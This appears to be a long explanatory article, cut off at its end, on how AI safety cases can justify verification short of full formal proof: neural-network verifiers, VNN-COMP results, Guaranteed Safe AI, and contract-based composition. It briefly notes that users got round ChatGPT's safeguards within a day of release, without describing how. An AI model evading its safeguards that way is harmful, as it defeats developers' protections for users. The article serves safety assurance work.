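# How to justify partial, compositional, runtime and statistical verification in an AI safety case

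## What is a safety case, and why must the choice of verification method be argued?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms write them, usually for a regulator who decides whether the system may operate. AI researchers have since taken up the idea, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) extended it to the most advanced AI systems.

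Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from verification, which means checking that a system does what its specification requires. The strongest kind is a mathematical proof about the whole system, but nobody can produce one for most AI systems. Developers instead prove selected properties, derive guarantees about the whole from guarantees about the parts, monitor the system while it runs, and test it to put a statistical bound on how often it fails. Each of these methods leaves something unchecked, and the developer has to explain why the system is still acceptably safe.

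The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Other industries followed, often after disasters. Hawkins (2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before industries adopted safety cases, regulators mostly prescribed detailed codes, and operators claimed safety by complying with them (Kelly, 2003, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*). Under a safety case regime, the operator has to argue that the system is safe.

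The developer must also justify the choice of verification method. Rushby (2010) points out in *Formalism in Safety Cases* that a prescriptive standard also rests on an argument, but an implicit one. Presumably the people who wrote the standard debated which tests and analyses would be enough, and then published only the list. A developer who draws up the list for one particular system can't rely on a debate others have already had, so the safety case must include that argument.

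### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that the rest of the case has to support. "The system is safe" is too vague to qualify. Kelly notes that absolute safety is unobtainable and that nobody can argue safety without a context, since almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting (his example is a house brick). The writer therefore has to define the claim's terms. In Hawkins's worked example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. Separate notes identify the pump by its design document, define routine use as use according to the user's guide, and define "adequately safe" as every risk being as low as is reasonably practicable. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also allows claims about probabilities.

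Evidence is the material that establishes facts, such as a test report, a proof or an operating record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Rushby takes a small example from the safety researcher Michael Holloway. The claim is that a control system is acceptably safe. The argument is that engineers have identified every hazard (H1, H2 and H3) and that the system eliminates each one or makes it sufficiently unlikely. The evidence is a hazard analysis, a formal verification showing that H1 cannot occur, and fault tree analyses for H2 and H3. A fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, which lets engineers estimate the event's probability. H2 could be catastrophic, so the case has to show that its probability is no more than one in a million per year.

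Rushby writes the top of this argument as a logical rule. With *H* standing for the set of all relevant hazards, it comes to:

appropriate(claim, system, context) ∧ ∀*h* ∈ *H*: handles(system, *h*) ⇒ safe(claim, system, context)

Under this rule, the system is safe in the sense claimed if the claim is the right one for this system in this context and the system handles every hazard in the set. A further rule counts a hazard as handled if the fault tree probability does not exceed the limit for a hazard of that severity and the software has a high enough integrity level, a grade that reflects how rigorously the developers built it. An automatic theorem prover can check in seconds that the conclusion follows, and can list every assumption it used. These assumptions include the completeness of the hazard analysis, which is a matter for human judgement, and the rule about fault trees. The logic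 includes an axiom that fault tree analysis is good enough for H2, so checking the logic cannot show whether that axiom is true.

In practice, the argument is the part people leave out. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of real safety cases, complains of hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables with little explanation of how they relate to the safety objectives. Feakins and colleagues find the same gap in a published template for AI systems, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

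Two notations help writers lay this out. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram in which rectangles hold claims ("goals"), parallelograms describe the reasoning step from one claim to those beneath it ("strategies") and circles point to evidence ("solutions"). Further symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body that maintains the notation, defines it in *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only three kinds of node, one for each element in its name. Adelard, the firm that developed CAE, treats the argument node as optional in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* where the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it. Leaving it out is sensible for "unit testing is complete", but much harder to defend for a claim that a system poses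 no risk of a certain kind. Neither notation makes an argument any truer, as SCSC explicitly says of GSN.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of how it must behave. Validation checks whether the specification itself is right for the job, because a system can meet a specification that is wrong.

In Hawkins's insulin pump example, the hazard log lists three dangers: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Suppose engineers turn these into requirements and correctly prove that the pump meets them all. Reports from earlier pumps then show that some patients have allergic reactions to the materials. The proofs are still correct, but the hazard log was incomplete, and so was the specification based on it. The top claim that the pump is adequately safe has therefore lost its support.

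AI systems make this harder because they often start without a full specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train generative models on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next token of text, and find out afterwards what the models can do. Anyone verifying such a model must first choose a property precise enough to check. The verification result will not show whether that property has much to do with safety, which is a question of validation.

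### Full formal proof and the four alternatives

A full formal proof shows that the whole system meets its safety specification in every environment covered by a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Its guarantee about the real system therefore depends on how well the model describes them. Partial, compositional, runtime and statistical verification depend on further conditions.

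| Approach | What it examines | Form of the result | Assumption on which it most depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formal proof | The whole system, against its whole safety specification | A theorem that holds in every environment in the model | The model matches the real system and its surroundings |
| Partial verification | Some properties, some parts or some regions of input | A theorem about that selection only | Whatever lies outside the selection is harmless or has other evidence behind it |
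| Compositional verification | The parts of the system and the connections between them | A guarantee about the whole, derived from guarantees about the parts | Each part's surroundings behave as its guarantee requires |
| Runtime verification | Behaviour while the system operates | A warning or an intervention when behaviour departs from the specification | The monitor notices in time, and the fallback (a simpler controller or a safe state) is itself safe |
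| Statistical verification | A sample of tests or operating records | An upper bound on the probability of failure, at a stated confidence level | The sample matches the situations that the system will meet in use |

The confidence level in the last row is how often, in the long run, the statistical procedure gives a correct bound. It does not measure how confident a reader should be in the safety case.

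The categories in the table can overlap because they describe different aspects of verification. "Partial" describes how much the verification covers, "compositional" how an engineer joins results together, "runtime" when the checking happens, and "statistical" the form of the guarantee. A piece of work can therefore carry two of these labels. For example, a monitor that watches the system at runtime may have its own formal proof, and a guarantee about one part may be statistical. Lee and colleagues take a similar view of evidence for AI systems. They count formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside empirical tests, field data and others, and they expect the families to overlap in any real case.

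Holloway's control system could use all four kinds of verification. The proof that H1 cannot occur is partial because it covers only one of three hazards. If the system contains a brake controller from an outside supplier, the supplier's own well-supported safety claim can serve as evidence in the larger case, a kind of reuse that Rushby describes. Deriving a guarantee about the whole system from that claim is compositional verification. If the proof about H1 assumes that two sensors never fail together, engineers can use runtime verification by building a monitor to check that assumption during operation. Where H2 depends on how often the software fails when called upon, statistical verification can bound the failure probability through random testing, provided that situations are as likely to occur in the tests as in real operation. Rushby considers such testing feasible down to a failure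 probability of about one in 10,000 per demand.

### Sound results that support the wrong claim

Even if the testers did everything properly, that last figure, at most one failure in 10,000 demands, is not enough to show that the limit for H2 of one in a million per year is met. That also depends on how often the plant calls on the software, which the testers did not measure. Assuming each failure on demand brings about H2, the figure just meets the limit if the plant calls on the software once a century. If the plant calls on it every day, a failure rate at that bound means a catastrophe roughly every 27 years. The test result is correct in both cases, but a safety case that quotes it without the demand rate has supported a claim about failures per demand, not the claim about H2.

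Proofs go wrong in the same way. Rushby's example is fault tolerance, the mechanisms that keep a system working when some of its components break. A formal proof can show that these mechanisms work as long as no more than a certain number of components fail, and only in certain ways. Rushby says many fault-tolerant systems fail because their components break in ways the designers had not assumed. Some algorithms for reaching agreement between unreliable computers require a signature on every message. These tolerate more faults than algorithms without signatures, but they fail if the signatures are flawed. Both kinds of algorithm can have correct proofs. Which proof belongs in the safety case depends on how far the engineers can trust the signatures, and they have to argue that separately.

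Sometimes the evidence is of a different kind from the claim. When a required probability of failure is too small to confirm by testing, developers usually show instead that they followed the practices set out for a high integrity level. Rushby objects that these practices are about correctness, and that there is no clear justification for converting an integrity level into a probability of failure. Whether or not he is right about a given standard, readers need an explanation of how evidence about a development process supports a claim about probability.

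Hawkins calls this sort of weakness an *undercutting* challenge. It attacks the link between a claim and its support, whereas a *rebuttal* is a reason to think that the claim is false. (Safety engineers call both kinds "defeaters".) In his example, a team claims to have identified all threats because it held a structured brainstorm. Producing a threat that is missing from the team's register is a rebuttal. Saying that structured brainstorms are a poor way to find threats is an undercutting challenge, and it is an objection to the choice of method. The team replies that recognised standards recommend such brainstorms, which is a good answer if those standards were written for that kind of system. For AI there is less guidance to appeal to, although some exists, such as the University of York's AMLAS for machine-learning components.

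In separate guidance on assurance cases, SCSC asks writers to justify any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim. Kelly's outline of a typical safety case report also includes an argument that the tools and methods, including the programming language and testing regime, suited the level of risk.

### Choosing the method that gives the right answer

The other reason to demand an argument is that developers can choose checks that favour their system. A developer usually wants to deploy the system and has some idea in advance of which checks it will pass. The developer can prove a property that is easy to prove and omit one that looks doubtful. If there are several plausible sets of test cases, the developer can report only the set with the best results. Every published result will be true, but a reviewer who sees only the results cannot tell what else the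 developer could have tried.

Critics of safety cases, most prominently the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, have long argued that the approach invites confirmation bias: a team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. Three defenders of the approach, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, dismiss some of the standard criticisms as resting on false premises but accept this one as credible. The notorious example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, who found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise, and that a competent one would have prevented the loss. The Nimrod team's failing was broader than a convenient choice of verification method. But the same bias is especially hard for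 a reviewer to spot in the choice of method, because a team can choose a convenient one without stating anything false.

Hawkins's remedy is to make developers look for challenges to their own argument each time they break a claim into smaller ones, and to keep the challenges and replies in the finished document. SCSC adds that writers must not leave out evidence against a claim; they should change the claim or the argument to account for it. Hawkins and Kelly both want developers to build the safety case alongside the system. A team that commits to a method before it has the results has much less room to choose whichever method gives the most favourable ones.

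A determined developer can still write a biased justification for a biased choice. Rushby reports one experienced practitioner's worry that regulators without a strong safety culture would accept almost any safety case after a show of diligence over minor details. But a written justification at least lets a competent reviewer ask why the developer proved a particular property, tested on particular inputs and left the rest to a monitor.

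## How much of an AI system can be proved safe, and what does a partial proof leave open?

Developers who offer less than a full formal proof usually say that a full proof was infeasible. That could mean that nobody could define "safe" precisely for the system, that nobody had a good enough mathematical model of its surroundings, or that the proof required too much computation. A faster verifier helps only with the third problem, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developer means.

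### Specification, surroundings and cost

Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how hard harm is to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The company could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but it would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Or it could pick a measurable stand-in, such as never recommending more than the maximum dose on a drug's label. A chatbot can satisfy that rule and still recommend two drugs that are dangerous together. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such gaps to matter more as systems get better at optimising, because a strong optimiser tends to find cases that satisfy the stand-in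 but not the real aim.

Engineers can prove things about how a neural network's outputs depend on its inputs without modelling its surroundings, such as "the brake command is at maximum whenever the distance reading is below ten metres". To prove that the car doesn't hit anyone, they also need a model of the brakes, the road and the people crossing it. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that developers turn to machine learning for open and changing environments, such as city streets, and for functions that nobody can program by hand. So the surroundings are often hardest to model where machine learning is most useful. Developers can train a model of the environment (a "world model") on data, but Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions don't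 establish that such a model is safe. Errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

Researchers have made the most measurable progress on reducing the computation that verification needs, but the amount needed is still a problem.

### How a neural-network verifier works

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition of the task. Take a network Φ, a set of inputs *X* and a set of unsafe outputs *S*. The verifier tries to show that

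∀*x* ∈ *X*: Φ(*x*) ∉ *S*

In words, no input in the set *X* leads to an unsafe output. *X* normally contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them all one at a time.

Many networks consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a toy network with one input *x* and two neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), output *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

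The input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

One method is constraint solving. The engineer writes the network as a set of equations, adds the condition *y* > 1.5, and uses a solver to search for an input that satisfies them all. If no such input exists, the property holds. Any input the solver finds is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. The search is difficult because each ReLU is either on or off, and the equations are different in each case. Two neurons have at most four on-off patterns, but 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good solvers rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

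A method that needs less computation passes the whole input region through the network and tracks bounds on the values. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once. This can't happen, since they depend on the same *x* in opposite ways. Better methods keep some of this dependence. A popular one uses zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. If two neurons share a direction, moving along it changes both of their values together.

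When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *h*₂ is zero and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *h*₁ is zero and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. The best current tools use this combination of bounding and splitting, called branch and bound. On a large network, the number of splits can grow until the tool runs out of time and returns "unknown". Many verifiers for large networks are therefore *sound* but not *complete*, meaning that in principle they never certify a false property, but they fail to certify some true ones.

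### What the tools could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools, and networks with up to 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

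| Network | Parameters | Number of inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the right class |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | The network avoids certain advisories in certain situations |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness range |
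| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same when anything from one pixel to all of them changes slightly |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The 94% figure is not the chance of success on a new network, because participants vote on which problem sets go into the main track and the people who propose a set choose its time limits. Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a region in which one pixel varies is much easier to bound than one in which all pixels vary. Bensalem and colleagues similarly observed in 2023 that existing methods were limited in either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that could vary.

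In a more sobering test, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that he had trained specifically to make proofs easier. He used 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 attempts timed out, including 14% of those on the worst network.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT (fourth place) had 94, and the newcomer Agate had 955 because of a late bug. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They can detect a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample or if someone built the problem with a known answer. A safety case that cites a verifier's result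 therefore needs to give a reason to trust the verifier.

Proofs about language models are much further behind. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs may have to try every text in the worst case. The task becomes manageable only when the set of inputs has a compact description, such as all texts that fit a pattern.

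*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the model's internals instead. It derives guaranteed bounds on attention, which determines how much weight each token gives to others, in the first two layers of GPT-2. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The bounds hold in small neighbourhoods around a handful of text samples, and they concern a quantity inside the network, which is far from a proof about what the model will write.

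### What the ACAS Xu proofs left out

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has become the standard example of useful proofs about neural networks. The version that researchers verify has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

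Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One of them forbids "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. To check it, the engineer translates "directly ahead and approaching" into ranges for the five inputs, and the verifier looks for a point in those ranges where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Researchers run four of the properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

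Two aircraft could still collide even if the network passes every check. Each property is about one advisory at one moment, so a network could advise a left turn, then a right turn a second later, and break none of them. To rule that out, engineers have to include the motion of both aircraft over time, which is called closed-loop verification. Some tools can do this, but it is a different and harder problem. The proofs also take the five input numbers as given. If a sensor reports an aircraft three kilometres away when it is really one kilometre away, the network may give good advice for the wrong situation. The proofs don't cover whether the aircraft carries out the turn, either.

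The proofs are still useful because they cover every input within the stated ranges, including combinations that testers might miss. In a safety case, they support the claim that the advisory networks don't make specific mistakes. Claims about the sensors, the sequence of advisories and the aircraft's response need separate evidence.

### Local robustness, and why it doesn't cover rain

Most proofs about image classifiers concern *local robustness*. An image *x* has a correct label, and the verifier tries to show that the network gives the same label to every image *x*′ that satisfies

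|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

If ε is 8/255, every pixel can become up to eight steps brighter or darker on a scale of 255. A proof that covers all these changes is a guarantee against an attacker who adds noise this faint to a picture.

Rain streaks and blurs the picture and can change some pixels by far more than eight steps, so the rainy picture lies outside the region that the proof covers. Most of that region consists of patterns of faint noise that no weather would produce. Increasing ε until the region includes rain doesn't work. If each pixel can change by half the brightness range, the region around every image contains the same plain grey picture, which no network can label both "stop sign" and "speed limit".

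A better approach is to describe the change itself. One set of problems in the competition covers the images that a camera would see as it moves, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Another puts a generative network in front of the classifier to distort the picture in realistic ways, and the verifier checks every distortion within some range. Engineers could do the same for rain. The proof would then cover all the rain that the generator can produce, and the safety case would have to argue that real rain looks like the generated rain.

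Local proofs also apply to one image at a time. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One of Kaulen's networks labelled 57.7% of its test images correctly at ε = 8/255, but had a certified accuracy of 34.6%. That figure describes a sample, so it supports a claim about images on the road only if the test set resembles them.

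### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should confront the missing specification and the missing environment model. Their programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, requires three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For example, they grade verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

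They argue, in part, that testing can't ensure that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the network. A huge, opaque model can propose a plan, and the verifier can check that plan against the world model before the system acts on it. The AI that finds the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy either, since a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

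Where people are involved, the world model can specify a set of things they might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but it can rule out useful behavior. For example, a car that must be safe whatever a pedestrian does may never be able to drive past one.

A plan proved safe in a world model may be unsafe in reality if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee over a thousand steps is only about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an error rate of about one in a million. Even a perfect proof can therefore give a weak guarantee, and most of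 the work is in justifying ε.

Their best argument is that every safety case depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a written world model at least lets a reviewer see and challenge those beliefs.

### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land or that the computer would survive a short circuit. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even flawless software would leave about 80% of the risk.

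Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guaranteeing that the risk from any DNA sequence a synthesis machine makes stays below a set bound. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

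One reader of Dickson's post called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The reader is right that this narrower claim is worth proving, and checking an order against a list of forbidden sequences requires no simulated bodies. But Dickson is still right about the broad claim that the machine makes nothing dangerous, which the narrower proof can't support because it doesn't show that the list is complete.

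Dickson's other practical worry is that, even with a valid proof about a machine, people may not be able to tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. This is a serious objection to the idea that anybody could check a safety proof for themselves. It matters less for a regulator who can inspect the hardware and software, although Dickson doubts that leading AI companies would agree to such inspections.

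Zac Hatfield-Dodds develops a widely used software testing tool and says he likes formal verification. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. He adds that many proofs treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which makes their conclusions irrelevant to the real program.

Rounding is a problem for verification. Before 2026, the VNN-COMP rules allowed a small tolerance in counterexamples, so two tools could in principle give contradictory answers that both counted as correct. The organisers tightened the rules, but they concede that borderline cases still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. Rounding doesn't make proofs irrelevant, because if engineers can bound the error, they can prove the property with a margin larger than that bound. At least one verifier,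 PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

The size of the model is a strong objection to proofs about its weights, but not to a scheme that checks its outputs. Hatfield-Dodds objects to that scheme too, saying of the original problem that adding a world model has "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Defenders of the programme can accept most of this, because moving the problem is useful if it becomes easier to examine, as it does for a lift or an insulin pump. For a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has yet shown that the world model would be easier to examine than the chatbot.

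### Do AI-written proofs change the picture?

Proofs have always needed scarce and expensive experts, and AI is starting to change that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding system, built the tool Vibecheck in two months under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, settling only 56 fewer problems than the winner (3,108 in total), and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. AI has also written proofs for ScenicProver, a framework that combines guarantees about parts of a system. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned the network into Python code, and his team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data.

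A developer who says that a proof would take too many expert hours therefore needs recent evidence. But AI-written work has to come with something that others can check. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) reports that when language models wrote the parts of a verifier that compute bounds, the code often contained errors that made it unfit even for a soundness check. A small trusted program can accept or reject a formal proof written by an AI, but if an AI writes a verifier that only answers "the property holds", a reviewer has to trust the verifier. The VNN-COMP organisers hope to eventually require proofs for such answers.

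Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the problem of defining harm. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help there too, by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree, but people still have to decide which draft is right. Modelling the environment also remains a problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that engineers can analyse formally, and points to early results in which researchers could measure the model's error. It is a research agenda and can't yet serve as evidence about a deployed product. Dickson granted in 2024 that AI would help with theorem proving but said that modelling and specification were harder, and Vibecheck's success is consistent with that view.

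### How to argue that a proof is infeasible

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot for questions about medicines gives no harmful advice, that a filter catches rewordings of known dangerous requests, and that the software never sends a prescription to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. The general claim that formal proof of AI systems is infeasible would be a poor reason to leave all three unproved.

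The obstacle to proving that a system won't give harmful advice is specifying what counts as harmful, so verifier speeds are irrelevant. The company should describe the definitions it tried and give examples of harmful advice that each one allowed or good advice that it ruled out.

The filter is more promising. One of the VNN-COMP problem sets uses small networks that classify sentences, including medical questions, after a larger model has turned each sentence into a list of numbers. Researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting points, and use the verifier to check whether everything in the box gets the right class. The company could do the same, but it would have to say that the proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box and explain how it chose the box.

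The approval rule concerns ordinary software, and the company should prove that the rule holds. The neural network elsewhere in the product is no reason to skip the proof, provided that the approval check doesn't depend on the network.

If verification requires too much computation, the company should report the tool and version it used, the hardware, the time limit, and how many properties ended in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Kaulen's figures are a good model for this. Citing NP-hardness isn't enough, because it concerns the worst case and tools routinely solve problems of this kind. The company should also say whether it tried a smaller network, or one trained to be easier to verify, and how that affected performance.

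The argument also needs a date, because verification tools are changing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets, and an AI had written one of the best tools. A company that relies on a failed verification attempt from 2024 should try again and include the date of its next attempt in the safety case.

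When a verifier times out, the property is neither proved nor disproved, so other evidence has to support the claim. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the property is false, and the company has to fix the system or weaken the claim. It can't list that property as too hard to prove. Bensalem and colleagues observe that failures in machine-learning models are all too easy to find.

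## When do guarantees about parts add up to a guarantee about the whole?

Engineers usually know more about the parts of a system than about the whole. A car maker might have a proof about its braking software, a data sheet for the radar and test results for the brakes. Before compositional verification can combine these into a guarantee about the car, engineers have to write contracts that state what each part needs from the others.

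### How contracts fit together

A contract consists of an assumption about a part's surroundings and a guarantee that the part delivers if the assumption holds. The contracts below describe an emergency braking system. They simplify an example from *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) and use invented numbers.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | The vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide | The reading is within 0.1 metres of the true distance |
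| Controller | The reading is within 0.1 metres of the true distance | It commands full braking whenever the true distance is 30 metres or less |
| Brakes | The road is dry and the controller commands full braking | The car loses 8 metres per second of speed every second until it stops |

Suppose the car is 30 metres behind a stationary van that is two metres wide. The van is wide enough to satisfy the sensor's assumption, so the sensor's contract guarantees a reading of at most 30.1 metres. The controller assumes that its readings are this accurate. Engineers say that the sensor's guarantee *discharges* this assumption, meaning that nobody has to take it on trust any longer. The controller is programmed to brake at any reading of 30.1 metres or less, so it commands full braking. That discharges one of the two parts of the brakes' assumption, and the other part is that the road is dry.

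At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the controller acts ten times a second, the car can travel up to two metres past the 30-metre mark before braking starts. The car therefore stops at least three metres short of the van.

No part discharges the assumptions about the width of the vehicle ahead and the dry road, so they become assumptions of the whole system. The calculation added three more: the car never goes faster than 20 metres per second, the van doesn't reverse, and the van starts more than 30 metres away. The last assumption is false if a driver cuts in 15 metres ahead. The safety case must either give evidence for every leftover assumption or restrict where people may use the car.

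A part satisfies its contract whenever the assumption is false or the guarantee is true. If a sensor's contract assumes that obstacles are at least 1.8 metres wide, the sensor can miss a motorcycle and still satisfy it. Circular contracts cause a similar problem. Suppose a camera's contract guarantees accurate readings if the car brakes smoothly, and the controller's contract guarantees smooth braking if the readings are accurate. If the readings are wrong and the braking is jerky, both contracts are still satisfied. Engineers can't use each guarantee to establish the other's assumption without a further argument, for example that the readings start out accurate and that smooth braking at each step keeps the next reading accurate.

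### Adding up probabilities

Few contracts about physical parts or neural networks hold every time. Suppose the sensor's contract holds on at least a fraction *p*₁ of trips and the brakes' contract on at least *p*₂. Then the sensor's contract fails on at most 1 − *p*₁ of trips and the brakes' on at most 1 − *p*₂. In the worst case the two never fail on the same trip, so the fraction of trips with at least one failure is the sum of the two. Both contracts hold on all the other trips:

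P(both hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

If the sensor's guarantee holds on 99% of trips and the brakes' guarantee holds on 98%, both hold on at least 97%. This bound is valid whether or not the failures are related, because it allows for the worst case, in which the two never fail on the same trip.

Each added part lowers the guarantee for the whole system by that part's own failure probability. With ten parts at 99% each, the guarantee is only 90%, and with a hundred it is 0%. Showing that the parts fail independently would raise the figure for ten parts only to about 90.4% (0.99¹⁰). To reach 99% for the whole system, each of the ten parts needs 99.9%.

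A system that needs all its parts to work can be less reliable than its weakest part. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that combines safety results automatically as developers assemble an AI system. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and a rule that Zhao calls conservative gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. That rule may suit some scores. But if the numbers were the probabilities that two contracts hold, and the system needed both, 0.6 would be the best case, and the guaranteed minimum would be 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.

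The two probabilities also have to refer to the same trips. If the sensor's supplier tested on motorways and the brakes' supplier tested in city traffic, the sum of their figures doesn't apply to either kind of driving.

### Combining confidence levels

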